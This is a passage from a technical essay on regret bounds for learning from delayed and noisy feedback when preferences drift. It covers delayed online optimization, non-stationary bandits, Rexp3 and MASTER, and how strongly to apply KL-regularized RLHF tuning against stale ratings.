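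Lara and Vega (2025), in *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization*, prove bounds closer to the form $\ell V_T$. Their cost functions need not be convex, but the gradient at every point must point usefully toward the best decision. Their regret is of order $d\sqrt{TP_T}$, where $P_T$ now measures the movement of each round's best decision. If gradients also shrink near the optimum, the regret is of order $dP_T$, which depends on $T$ only through $P_T$. Their proof includes the step that produced $\ell V_T$, since each movement enters the sum at most $d-1$ times.

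### Stragglers, intervals and predictions

Three papers from 2026 remove restrictions from this theory. One of them, *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that gradients arrive in order and still gets a leading term that depends on the total delay, not the maximum. Suppose that 999 of 1000 gradients arrive on time and one is 500 rounds late. The worst-case rate of Wan and colleagues contains the square root of the maximum delay times $T$, which is 501,000. The rate of Qiu and colleagues instead contains the square root of the number of rounds plus the total delay, which is 1500. The single late gradient therefore makes the first square root about 18 times as large as the second.

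Their method penalizes the learner for changing its decision, and the penalty grows with the number of outstanding gradients. The learner therefore accumulates gradients and moves only when their sum is large enough to outweigh the penalty. The bound still contains a term proportional to $P_T$ times the largest number of gradients missing at once. This term is small when only one gradient is late, but it can be large when all the feedback is late and the target moves a lot.

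A bound over the whole horizon also allows the entire loss to fall in the month after the user changes. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds on every interval at once. The leading term for each interval depends only on the interval's length and the path length and delay accumulated within it. The algorithm runs many learners, each active only on its own interval, and combines the active ones. Earlier interval guarantees with delay compared the learner with a fixed decision on each interval and depended on the longest delay anywhere in the horizon.

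Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence*, let the learner use predictions of gradients that have not yet arrived. If the predictions are perfect, the regret is bounded by a constant, however long the delay or the path. Otherwise it grows with the prediction error. The random draws behind the $\ell V_T$ lower bound make such predictions impossible, but a user's steady progress might allow fairly good ones. When predictions are bad, the bound is large, because for a lag of $\ell$ rounds it contains a factor $\ell^{3/2}$. For a lag of 50 this is about 354, whereas the rate of Wan and colleagues contains $\sqrt{\ell}$, or about 7. Abdullah and colleagues note that a learner that ignored predictions could achieve a factor proportional to $\ell$. Their method also needs forecasts of some of the learner's own future decisions,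 which depend on the gradients it is trying to predict.

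## What is lost when the reward must be learned from noisy and late feedback

The bound of $2\ell V_T$ for a lag assumes exact records of every action's old reward. Each rating is only a noisy sample of a single action's reward, so a company has to average many ratings, including older ones. It therefore acts on a partly outdated estimate even if it receives every rating immediately.

### How far back to average

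Suppose the user marks each answer as good or bad. She marks the bare code as good with probability 0.8 and the long explanation with probability 0.5. After 20 ratings of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true gap of 0.3 is about twice the standard error. If the probabilities were 0.525 and 0.475, the company would need nearly 900 ratings of each for the same certainty, and her wishes might well change before it had collected them.

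Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. Consider a policy that uses only the ratings from the last $w$ rounds. Each change in the reward distorts its estimates for at most $w$ rounds, so by the same counting as for a lag, staleness costs about $wV_T$ in total. The window holds $w/K$ ratings per action on average, and an average of $n$ ratings is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so noise costs about $\sqrt{K/w}$ a round. The cost of trying out poor actions is of the same size, since a good bandit algorithm loses about $\sqrt{Kw}$ over $w$ rounds compared with the best fixed action. Up to constant factors, the regret is therefore

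$$wV_T+T\sqrt{K/w}.$$

For $K=2$, $T=1000$ and $V_T=2$, this gives:

| Window $w$ | 10 | 50 | 79 | 200 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staleness, $wV_T$ | 20 | 100 | 158 | 400 | 2000 |
| Noise, $T\sqrt{K/w}$ | 447 | 200 | 159 | 100 | 45 |
| Sum | 467 | 300 | 317 | 500 | 2045 |

The sum has a minimum of about $1.9\,(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ at $w=K^{1/3}(T/2V_T)^{2/3}$, which is 50 rounds here. The two terms are equal at $w=K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, or 79 rounds, where the sum is 6 per cent above its minimum.

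The company needs to know $V_T$ to choose the window, but even a rough estimate helps a lot. If its estimate is eight times too small, it picks a window four times too long, and the sum rises from 300 to 500. If its estimate is eight times too large, it picks a window of 12 or 13 rounds, and the sum rises to about 425.

### The matching lower bound

No policy can improve on the order $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. Besbes and colleagues prove this for rewards that are 0 or 1 and budgets between $1/K$ and $T/K$. For some constant $C$, every policy has a regret of at least

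$$C\,(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

on some reward sequence within the budget.

Their proof resembles the argument for the lower bound of $(1-1/K)\,\ell V_T$ under a lag, except that noise hides the good action. It splits the horizon into batches of $\Delta$ rounds. In each batch, one action succeeds with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ and all the others succeed with probability $1/2$. The good action is drawn at random and independently for each batch, so ratings from earlier batches don't help identify it. A policy needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ ratings of the good action to recognize it, but each action gets only $\Delta/K$ ratings per batch on average. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/\Delta}$, the batch ends before the policy can reliably identify the good action. The policy then loses about $\varepsilon$ in a large share of rounds, or about $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$ in total.

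Shorter batches make this loss larger, but they also use more of the budget. There are about $T/\Delta$ boundaries, and each can use up $\varepsilon$, so the construction needs

$$\frac{T}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\Delta}}\le V_T .$$

The shortest batch that satisfies this is $\Delta=K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, the window length at which staleness and noise cause equal loss. Substituting it into the loss gives the rate. In the example, the batches are 79 rounds long and the good action's expected reward is higher by about 0.16.

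The May 2014 version of the proof gives the constant as 1/8, but its last step doesn't support this, because it subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(4/3)}\approx 0.54$ from $1/2$, which gives a negative number. Repeating the calculation with a lead a quarter as large gives a constant of about 0.058, so the order of the bound still holds. For $K=2$, $T=1000$ and $V_T=2$, the lower bound on the loss is only about 9 rounds' worth of reward.

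### Restarting a standard algorithm

Besbes and colleagues use an algorithm called Rexp3 to show that a policy can reach this rate. Rexp3 runs an older algorithm, Exp3, and restarts it from scratch after every batch of $\Delta$ rounds.

Exp3 keeps a weight for each action, and all the weights start at 1. In each round, it usually draws an action with probability proportional to its weight, but with a small probability $\gamma$ it draws one uniformly at random. It estimates the action's reward by dividing the reward it receives by the probability of choosing that action. The division makes up for the rounds in which it didn't choose the action, so the estimate is correct on average. Exp3 then multiplies the action's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the estimate.

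The proof of the upper bound splits the loss in each batch in two. One part is the loss of the best fixed action in the batch, compared with the oracle. If $V_j$ is the variation inside batch $j$, this action can never trail the best one by more than $2V_j$. Otherwise the rival would have been ahead in every round of the batch, and the fixed action would not have been the best. Summed over batches, this part is at most $2\Delta V_T$. The other part is the static regret of Exp3, which is at most $2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{\Delta K\ln K}$ in each batch. The total is therefore at most

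$$2\Delta V_T+\Big(\frac{T}{\Delta}+1\Big)\,2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{\Delta K\ln K}.$$

This is the window calculation again, with explicit constants. Choosing $\Delta=(K\ln K)^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$ gives regret of order $(K\ln K\cdot V_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which matches the lower bound except for the factor $(\ln K)^{1/3}$. Any algorithm with static regret of order $\sqrt T$ could replace Exp3. So algorithms designed to minimize static regret are still useful over short enough periods, even though static regret is a poor measure of performance when the reward changes.

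In the example, Rexp3 would restart every 71 rounds and draw uniformly at random in about one round in ten. The bound above then comes to about 676, compared with a largest possible loss of 1000. The theory therefore fixes how the worst-case loss grows but says little about its size at this horizon, since it allows anything from 9 to 676. (Besbes and colleagues also simulated Rexp3, and a later section compares the growth of its regret with the theoretical rate.)

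### When the reward keeps changing

When the reward never changes, the best worst-case regret grows as $\sqrt T$. With any fixed positive variation budget, it grows as $T^{2/3}$, so over a million rounds the loss rises from the order of 1,000 to the order of 10,000. Besbes and colleagues also cover budgets that grow with the horizon. If $V_T$ grows as $T^{b}$ with $b$ below 1, the best achievable regret grows as $T^{(2+b)/3}$, and the average loss per round still shrinks to zero.

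If $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret. Writing $V_T=vT$, where $v$ is the drift per round, the rate becomes

$$(Kv)^{1/3}\,T .$$

With two actions and $v=0.002$, the loss is about 0.16 a round, however long the policy runs. A user whose wishes keep changing at a steady pace fits this case, and learning from her past ratings never brings the loss down to zero. A user whose wishes stop changing after a year of learning to program fits the fixed-budget case.

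The loss grows only with the cube root of the speed of change. If the user changes half as fast, the policy can average over a longer window, but the loss falls by only 21 per cent. For the loss to halve, the user would have to change one eighth as fast.

### Adding the lag

Now suppose that the ratings also arrive $\ell$ rounds late. A window of $w$ rounds then holds ratings that are between $\ell$ and $\ell+w-1$ rounds old. The cost of staleness rises to about $(\ell+w)V_T$, but the cost of noise stays the same because the window holds as many ratings as before. Since $\ell V_T$ does not depend on $w$, the best window is also the same, and the total regret is of order

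$$(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\ell V_T .$$

This result is derived here and is not a published theorem. The lower bound holds because late ratings are no better than prompt ones and noisy ratings are no better than exact records. The worst-case regret is therefore at least the larger of the two lower bounds already given, which is at least half their sum.

The upper bound also holds if the company gets a noisy rating of every action in every round. Apart from the first rounds, the regret is then at most $2(\ell+w)V_T+2T\sqrt{\ln(2K)/(2w)}$. The bound is less certain when the company gets ratings only for the answers it gave, because the policy has to choose what to try next before it sees the results of its latest trials. Rexp3 would do badly, since it would choose without feedback for $\ell$ rounds after every restart. With batches of 71 rounds and a lag of 50, that is 50 of every 71 rounds. A policy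 that carries its estimates over from one batch to the next should do better, but the window calculation does not prove this.

The lag term is the larger of the two once

$$\ell> K^{1/3}\Big(\frac{T}{V_T}\Big)^{2/3},$$

which is the batch length from the lower bound, or 79 rounds in the example:

| Lag $\ell$ | 0 | 10 | 50 | 79 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and window, $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 159 | 159 | 159 | 159 | 159 |
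| Lag, $\ell V_T$ | 0 | 20 | 100 | 158 | 400 |
| Sum | 159 | 179 | 259 | 317 | 559 |

A lag of ten rounds hardly matters, because the policy already averages over several dozen rounds. Removing a lag of 200 rounds would cut the sum by more than two thirds.

The crossover depends on how much feedback there is. If rewards drift by 0.02 a day and the assistant gives ten answers a day, the drift is 0.002 a round and the crossover of 79 rounds is about eight days. Now suppose the company serves many users who all want the same thing and change together, and so gets 10,000 ratings a day. The drift per round is a thousand times smaller, and the crossover is about 7,900 rounds, or 0.8 of a day. The loss from noise falls from 0.16 to 0.016 per answer, but the loss from a one-week lag is about 7 × 0.02 = 0.14 per answer in both cases. More data reduces only the loss from noise, so for a system with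 many users the delay in retuning is likely to matter more than the number of ratings.

### Delayed feedback and abrupt changes

One can check the lag term against Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, who study rewards that change abruptly at $\Gamma$ moments and stay constant in between. Every reward arrives $D$ rounds late. For algorithms that use only these late rewards, they prove that the worst-case regret is at least of order

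$$\min\Big\{T,\ \sqrt{K(\Gamma+1)T}+(\Gamma+1)D\Big\}.$$

The proof assumes that the algorithm receives the time of each change, which is a large advantage. Even so, each constant stretch is a new bandit problem, and a stretch of $n$ rounds adds regret of about $\sqrt{Kn}$ from learning and $D$ from waiting for feedback.

If every change moves the rewards by close to the full range from 0 to 1, then $V_T$ is about $\Gamma$, and the waiting term is about $\ell V_T$, as in the derivation. The extra $D$ comes from the first $D$ rounds, when no feedback has arrived. The variation budget gives a smaller loss when changes are smaller. With a lag of 50, ten changes of 0.1 lose about 50 under the budget, while the worst case for ten changes of any size is of order 500. The learning terms differ because a limit on the number of changes and a limit on total variation allow different sequences. With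 $K=2$, $T=1000$ and two changes, $\sqrt{K(\Gamma+1)T}$ is 77, whereas a budget of 2 gives 159 because the reward may then change in many small steps.

Regret becomes proportional to $T$ once the delay $D$ is about as long as a stretch of constant reward, $T/(\Gamma+1)$, because the reward has changed by the time feedback about it arrives. In a stationary problem with random rewards, a constant delay adds regret of order $D$ only once.

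Vernade and colleagues show that faster signals can avoid most of this cost. In their example, a system recommends books. It learns at once whether the user downloads a book, but learns only much later whether she reads it. The popularity of books changes, and with it the probability of a download. They assume that the probability of reading a downloaded book stays the same. Their algorithm therefore estimates download probabilities from a recent window and reading probabilities from the whole history. For $S$ possible signals, and ignoring logarithms and a smaller term, its regret is at most of order

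$$T^{2/3}(\Gamma KS)^{1/3}+SD .$$

The delay now enters once for each signal, not once for each change.

In tests with four actions, three signals, 8,000 rounds, three abrupt changes and delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds, the algorithm did better than every method that had no extra information. Regret grew linearly for the methods that ignored the signals. With long delays, it also grew linearly for a method that ignored the signals but restarted exactly when each change happened.

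The benefit depends on a stable link between signal and reward. In another test, with a delay of 500, the signal was random and unrelated to the reward in a fraction of the rounds. When that fraction was 0.1 or 0.3, the algorithm still learned and outperformed the methods that ignored the signals. When it was 0.5, none of the methods tested solved the problem.

For the assistant, the fast signal could be whether the user copies the code, and the slow reward could be whether she still uses the service a month later. But the meaning of copying may change as the user progresses. In April she copies code because it works, and in October she may copy it to fix its mistakes by hand. An algorithm that still relied on the April link between copying and continued use would then have an outdated estimate of the reward that copying predicts.

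### An unknown budget

Rexp3 needs the budget to set its batch length. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, remove this requirement with a method called MASTER. It takes an algorithm that works when the environment is nearly constant and adds tests for change. Let $L$ be the number of stretches within which nothing changes. Without knowing $L$ or the budget, and up to logarithmic factors, MASTER has a regret of at most order

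$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{LT},\ V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\Big\},$$

where the formula leaves out the number of actions. The result also covers episodic reinforcement learning, where each policy plays the role of an action. Previous work had achieved this for bandits, but with methods specialized to them.

MASTER has to detect when an action that used to be poor becomes good. An ordinary bandit algorithm rarely tries such an action, so it may take a very long time to detect the change. MASTER therefore starts fresh copies of the algorithm at random moments. Each copy starts without old estimates, so it tries all the actions again. Some copies are short and some are long, and MASTER pauses the longer ones while a shorter one runs. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, it schedules about eight copies of 16 rounds each.

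The method then applies two tests, which compare the rewards earned with the base algorithm's optimistic estimates of the best achievable reward. In a constant environment, these estimates should be at least as high as what any copy earns. If a recent copy earns clearly more than the lowest estimate in the block, some action must have improved. If the rewards in the block fall clearly short of the estimates, the actions in use must have become worse. In either case, MASTER discards what it has learned and restarts.

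The guarantee concerns how regret grows at very long horizons. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated the detector's thresholds with all the constants included. The tests compare average rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, with these thresholds, which contain large constants and logarithms. By their formula, the threshold of the first test at $T=100{,}000$ is at least 34, so no sequence of rewards could cross it. They conclude that the detector cannot work at horizons below 1.24 billion rounds, or below 143 billion for a bandit with two actions.

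The minimum of 1.24 billion rounds applies to the first test. The paper's lemma gives the second test a threshold one third as high, and the same arithmetic puts its minimum at about 80 million rounds in the most favourable case. That is still far more rounds than most applications involve, and more answers than one user will ever read. The regret bound is uninformative for even longer, because with its constants included it exceeds $T$, the largest possible loss, until about $4\times10^{14}$ rounds.

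Gerogiannis and colleagues then simulated bandits with five actions and up to 100,000 rounds, averaging over 4,000 runs. MASTER declared no changes in any setting they report, and its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted with probability 0.05 in each round. Methods that used a standard statistical test for change did better, but they also missed many small changes. One of them declared 69 changes on average when there were 101 evenly spaced changes of moderate size, and about 22 when the worst action instead moved ahead of the best one by only 0.005 to 0.05.

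Their criticism does not refute Wei and Luo's theorem, since a method can have the best possible growth rate and still be useless at practical horizons. But it does mean that MASTER's tests are not a reliable way to detect a change in one user's preferences. They tested their alternative only on abrupt changes between constant stretches, whereas a user's gradual progress may never produce a jump large enough to detect. For slow drift, a window based on a rough guess of the budget seems safer.

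### Smooth change

The lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ depends on how sharply rewards can change. Jia, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, treat each action's mean reward as a curve over the whole period, sampled at $T$ moments. They prove that the same lower bound holds even when the curve's slope is limited, which rules out jumps, because the curve can still turn sharply.

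The rate improves when the slope itself can change only gradually. Their policy, which also restarts periodically, then has regret of order $K^{4/5}T^{3/5}$ up to logarithms. They prove more generally that the worst-case regret is at least of order

$$T^{(s+1)/(2s+1)},$$

where $s=1$ limits the slope, $s=2$ also limits how fast the slope changes, and so on. This gives the exponents 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7 for $s=1$, 2 and 3. As $s$ grows, the exponent approaches 1/2, which is the rate for rewards that never change. Jia and colleagues have matching policies only for $s=1$ and $s=2$, and conjecture that the pattern continues.

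The improved bound depends more strongly on the number of actions, $K$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $K^{4/5}T^{3/5}$ is smaller than $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ only if $T$ exceeds $K^7$, which is 128 rounds for two actions and 10 million for ten.

Smooth reward curves may help more with a lag than with noise. If the company had exact old rewards, it could extend each curve along its latest slope. Suppose the slope changes by at most $c$ over the whole period. The forecast error for a lag of $\ell$ rounds is then about $c(\ell/T)^2/2$, and the greedy policy on the forecasts loses at most about $c\,\ell^2/T$ in total. With $T=1000$, $c=2$ and a lag of 50, this is about 5, while the bound of $2\ell V_T$ for acting on the old rewards is 200 at $V_T=2$. Noise would remove much of this gain, because a slope is harder to estimate than an average.

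*Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) requires only the gaps between the best action's reward and the others to change smoothly. The rewards themselves can be arbitrarily rough. For example, a user who rates everything more generously on some days than on others fits this condition, as long as the gaps stay the same.

### Changes of the best action

Another refinement limits only how often the best action changes. Jia and colleagues cite a known result that the EXP4 algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KmT}$, up to logarithms, against any sequence of actions that changes $m$ times. The $L$ in Wei and Luo's bound also counts changes in the rewards that leave the best action the same.

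Comparing the two rates gives a simple condition. The bound $\sqrt{KmT}$ is smaller than $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when

$$m<\frac{T}{K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}},$$

that is, when the best action changes less than once per batch of the lower-bound construction. In the running example, this means at most 12 changes in 1000 rounds. A user who switches once from long explanations to bare code has $m=1$, and $\sqrt{KmT}$ is then about 45, compared with 159 for the variation budget. The lag still adds a cost, because for up to $\ell$ rounds after the switch the policy has no evidence of it.

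### Less noise

With cleaner ratings, a shorter window is enough. Zhang, in an October 2026 preprint, works out how much this helps. Let $Q$ be an upper limit on the sum over rounds of the largest reward variance of any action. If the company knows both $Q$ and $V_T$, the best worst-case regret is, up to one logarithmic factor, the smaller of $T$ and

$$K+\sqrt{KQ}+(KQV_TT)^{1/3}+\sqrt{KT}\,\min\big(V_T,\sqrt{V_T}\big).$$

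The variance of a rating between 0 and 1 is at most $1/4$, so $Q$ is at most $T/4$. When $Q = T/4$, the third term gives the usual rate of $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If the budget is at least 1, the last term dominates once $Q$ falls below about $\sqrt{KV_TT}$. In the running example, this threshold is about 63, or an average variance of 0.063 per round.

The last term remains even when the ratings contain no noise. A company that gives only long explanations learns exactly how much the user likes them but nothing about how much she would like the bare code, so it has to keep trying both. If it tries every action once in each interval of $h$ rounds, it loses up to about $KT/h$ in reward from these checks and up to $2hV_T$ from acting on the latest check. The sum is smallest when $h$ is about $\sqrt{KT/(2V_T)}$, which is 22 rounds in the example, and it is then of order $\sqrt{KV_TT}$. If the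 budget is below 1, the company can lose less. After one exact rating of each action, it can drop any action that trails the best by more than $2V_T$, because that action can never catch up, and the remaining checks then lose little reward.

Zhang also shows that no single policy can achieve all of these rates without knowing the budget, and that the factor by which it falls short in the worst case grows at least as fast as $(T/K)^{1/4}$. Suppose one action always earns $1/2$, and every other action earns $1/4$, but one of them may jump to $3/4$ at an unknown time. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, a policy that checks the second action so rarely that it loses only about 1 when nothing changes can lose on the order of 500 when there is a jump. If it checks enough to lose about 25 when nothing changes, the loss from a jump falls to the order of 50. This doesn't contradict Wei and Luo, whose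 bound is of order $\sqrt T$ even if nothing changes.

Cleaner ratings also make shorter lags matter. If checking and lag are the only sources of loss, the total loss is of order $\sqrt{KV_TT}+\ell V_T$, by the same reasoning as before, and the lag dominates once $\ell$ exceeds $\sqrt{KT/V_T}$. In the running example, this threshold falls from 79 rounds to 32. A company that pays for more careful ratings but delivers them a month later may gain very little.

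## Whether optimizing harder against the old reward adds to the loss

The greedy policy in the last two sections always takes the action that looks best on the old data. Companies seldom optimize a language model that far. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fit a model to people's ratings, rewards well-rated answers and penalizes moving away from the model's starting behaviour. A company that suspects its ratings are out of date could optimize less by increasing the weight of the penalty.

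### A policy with adjustable strength

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the reference policy, the one from which tuning starts, takes action $a$. Let $s(a)$ be the stale reward of the action and $r(a)$ its current reward. A policy of strength $\beta$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta s(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a p(a)\,e^{\beta s(a)} .$$

If one action's stale reward is 0.1 higher than another's, exponential tilting multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by $e^{0.1\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=10$. At $\beta=0$ the policy is the reference policy, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the greedy one.

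The tilted policy is the best answer to a precise question. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$ measures how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference. For every policy $\pi$, writing out the definitions gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[s]-\tfrac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)=\tfrac1\beta\log Z-\tfrac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta).$$

The last divergence is zero if $\pi=\pi_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_\beta$ maximizes the stale reward minus the penalty $\mathrm{KL}/\beta$. In the April example, if the reference policy picks the two styles equally often, a strength of about 2.1 gives the assistant that picks the long explanation 70 per cent of the time.

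### When more strength helps

A small increase in $\beta$ raises the probability of every action whose stale reward is above the policy's average, and lowers the others:

$$\frac{d\pi_\beta(a)}{d\beta}=\pi_\beta(a)\big(s(a)-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[s]\big).$$

Multiplying by the current reward and summing over actions gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r,s).$$

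Harder optimization therefore helps as long as, among the actions the policy now takes, those that used to be better still tend to be better. The average old reward always rises with $\beta$, because its derivative in $\beta$ is the variance of the old reward under the policy. The old ratings will therefore show steady progress even when harder optimization no longer helps.

If $\delta=r-s$ is the change in each action's reward, the covariance of $r$ and $s$ is $\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Cov}(\delta,s)$. When no reward has changed by more than $\varepsilon$, $\mathrm{Cov}(\delta,s)$ is at least $-\varepsilon$ times the standard deviation of $s$, so optimizing harder is sure to help while that standard deviation exceeds $\varepsilon$. Early in tuning, when the policy still gives answers of very different quality, a modest drift does not matter much. Later, the remaining answers have similar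 old ratings, and the drift can determine which of them is better.

With two actions, the covariance is the product of both probabilities, one action's lead under the old reward, and the same action's lead under the current reward, so its sign doesn't depend on $\beta$. In October, every increase in $\beta$ lowers the reward, from 0.65 when the assistant picks both styles equally often to 0.5 when it always picks the long explanation. The reward can rise and then fall as $\beta$ increases only if there are at least three actions.

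### A thousand responses

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give any of 1000 responses. Under the old reward, one response scored 1.0, 99 scored 0.8 and 900 scored 0.5. The first response's reward is now 0, perhaps because it recommends a software library that no longer exists, and the other rewards are unchanged.

| Strength $\beta$ | 0 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the old favourite | 0.1% | 8% | 35% | 97% |
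| Average stale reward | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Average current reward | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Covariance of current and stale reward | 0.008 | −0.001 | −0.036 | −0.005 |

The current reward peaks at a strength of about 11.8. Up to that point, tuning mostly replaces responses worth 0.5 with responses worth 0.8. By $\beta=12$, the policy gives a response worth 0.5 less than a fifth of the time, and further tuning mostly moves probability from the 99 good responses to the worthless one.

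Now suppose that the favourite is still worth 1.0 and that one of the 900 ordinary responses has fallen from 0.5 to 0. The reference policy loses 0.0005 from this. The loss is 0.0001 at $\beta=12$ and about a billionth at $\beta=40$, where the policy earns a current reward of 0.99. Harder optimization makes this drift almost harmless because the policy almost never gives the response that fell. If the favourite had fallen by the same 0.5, the policy at $\beta=40$ would earn 0.51, so the size of the fall doesn't fully explain the difference between the two cases.

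### Two guarantees

Let $a^*$ be the action that is best now, and let $p$ be its probability under the reference policy. The sum $Z$ contains the term $p\,e^{\beta s(a^*)}$, so $\frac1\beta\log Z$ is at least $s(a^*)-\log(1/p)/\beta$. By the identity above, the tilted policy's stale reward is at least as large. Going from stale to current rewards costs at most $\varepsilon$ for the policy and $\varepsilon$ for $a^*$, so

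$$r(a^*)-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[r]\le 2\varepsilon+\frac{\log(1/p)}{\beta}.$$

This bound never gets worse as $\beta$ rises. In the greedy limit it becomes the $2\varepsilon$ bound for a lag, without the allowance for the old lead. A language model may assign a tiny probability to any particular long answer, which makes $\log(1/p)$ large. But the same argument works for a group of good answers, if $p$ is the probability of the whole group and the comparison is with the worst answer in it.

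The second guarantee compares the policy with the best one that faces the same penalty. Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the policy tilted by the current reward instead of the stale one. The identity, now applied to $r$, shows that acting on the stale reward loses exactly

$$\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi^*_\beta),$$

where the loss counts both the reward and the penalty. This quantity has two upper limits. No action's probability differs between the two policies by more than a factor of $e^{2\beta\varepsilon}$, so the divergence is at most $2\beta\varepsilon$ and the loss at most $2\varepsilon$. The other limit comes from turning the current reward into the stale one gradually. Let $\pi_\tau$ be the policy tilted by $r+\tau(s-r)$, with $\tau$ running from 0 to 1. Then

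$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi^*_\beta)=\beta^2\int_0^1\tau\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\tau}(s-r)\,d\tau\le\frac{\beta^2\varepsilon^2}{2},$$

since a quantity between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has a variance of at most $\varepsilon^2$. The loss is therefore at most

$$\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2}\Big).$$

Here, optimizing harder adds to the loss until $\beta$ reaches $4/\varepsilon$. Only the variance of the drift matters, so a user who starts rating every answer 0.1 higher causes no loss.

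A weakly tuned policy loses little from a short lag because the loss bound is quadratic in the drift. Suppose, as in the last two sections, that the reward moves by 0.002 a round for 1000 rounds, and let $\beta=10$. A lag of 50 rounds gives a drift of at most 0.1 and a loss of at most 0.05 a round, or 50 in total. A lag of 10 rounds gives a loss of at most 2 in total. The greedy bounds were 200 and 40, but they use the stricter comparison with the best action.

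### Why the guarantees agree

The comparison policy in the second guarantee is itself weak when $\beta$ is small, because the penalty keeps it near the reference. It trails the best action by up to $\log(1/p)/\beta$. Adding that shortfall to the loss from drift gives a bound against the best action again. With a drift of 0.05 and $p=0.001$, the parts are:

| Strength $\beta$ | 10 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
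|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of the best KL-limited policy | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Added by acting on the stale reward | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bound on the loss against the best action | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Optimizing harder against the old reward increases the loss from drift but reduces the loss from staying close to the reference policy. The sum of the bounds on these two losses is smallest at $\beta=\sqrt{2\log(1/p)}/\varepsilon$, where it is $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\log(1/p)}$. That is below the greedy limit of $2\varepsilon$ only if $p$, the probability that the reference policy picks the right action, is above $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. A moderate strength therefore gives the better guarantee when $p$ is above this threshold, and maximum strength gives the better one when $p$ is below it.

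With two equally likely actions, the best optimization strength against unknown drift is $1/\varepsilon$, which halves the worst-case loss from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Suppose A led by $x$ under the old reward. If B has overtaken it, A now trails by at most $2\varepsilon-x$, and the policy picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-x/\varepsilon})$. If A is still ahead, its lead is at most $2\varepsilon+x$, and the policy picks B with probability $1/(1+e^{x/\varepsilon})$. In both cases the expected loss is the gap times the probability of picking the worse action, and its upper bound is largest at $x=0$, where it equals $\varepsilon$. No policy has a smaller worst-case loss, because when the old rewards are tied, either action may now be worse by $2\varepsilon$, and every policy picks one of them at least half the time.

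For the April assistant with a drift of 0.4, this strength is 2.5, and the assistant picks the long explanation 73 per cent of the time. This is close to the 70 per cent assistant, which did better than the fully tuned one in October and worse in April. Optimizing less hard also helps in the example where two actions swap rewards of 1 and 0.9 every 50 rounds. The greedy policy with a lag of 50 lost 95 there, while a policy with a strength of 10 loses about 69. Campolongo and Orabona's penalty for moving away from the current decision protects against the same kind of reversal.

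### Drift of every action and drift on average

In the example of the fallen favourite, $\varepsilon$ is 1, so neither guarantee limits the loss. Yet the rewards of 999 of the 1000 responses haven't changed, and the average change under the reference policy is 0.001. Someone who re-rated 100 random responses from the reference policy would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no change.

Tuning can turn a small average change into a large loss because it raises the probability of some responses enormously. The factor for any response is at most

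$$e^{\beta(\max s-\mathbb E_p[s])}$$

and can never exceed one over the response's reference probability. If the average change is $d$, the gap between the policy's stale and current reward is at most $d$ times the largest such factor. At $\beta=12$ the favourite's probability has risen 82-fold, and 82 × 0.001 is the gap of 0.08 in the table. At $\beta=40$ the factor is 968. So if drift is small only on average, optimizing harder can add to the loss until the policy gives almost nothing but the fallen response. If drift is small for every action, the total harm stays within $2\varepsilon$ at any strength.

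This affects what a company should re-rate. A hundred answers drawn from the tuned policy at $\beta=12$ would almost certainly include the old favourite whose reward has fallen, but probably not an ordinary response that has become excellent. The company would have to sample more widely to find one.

### Errors that come from too little data

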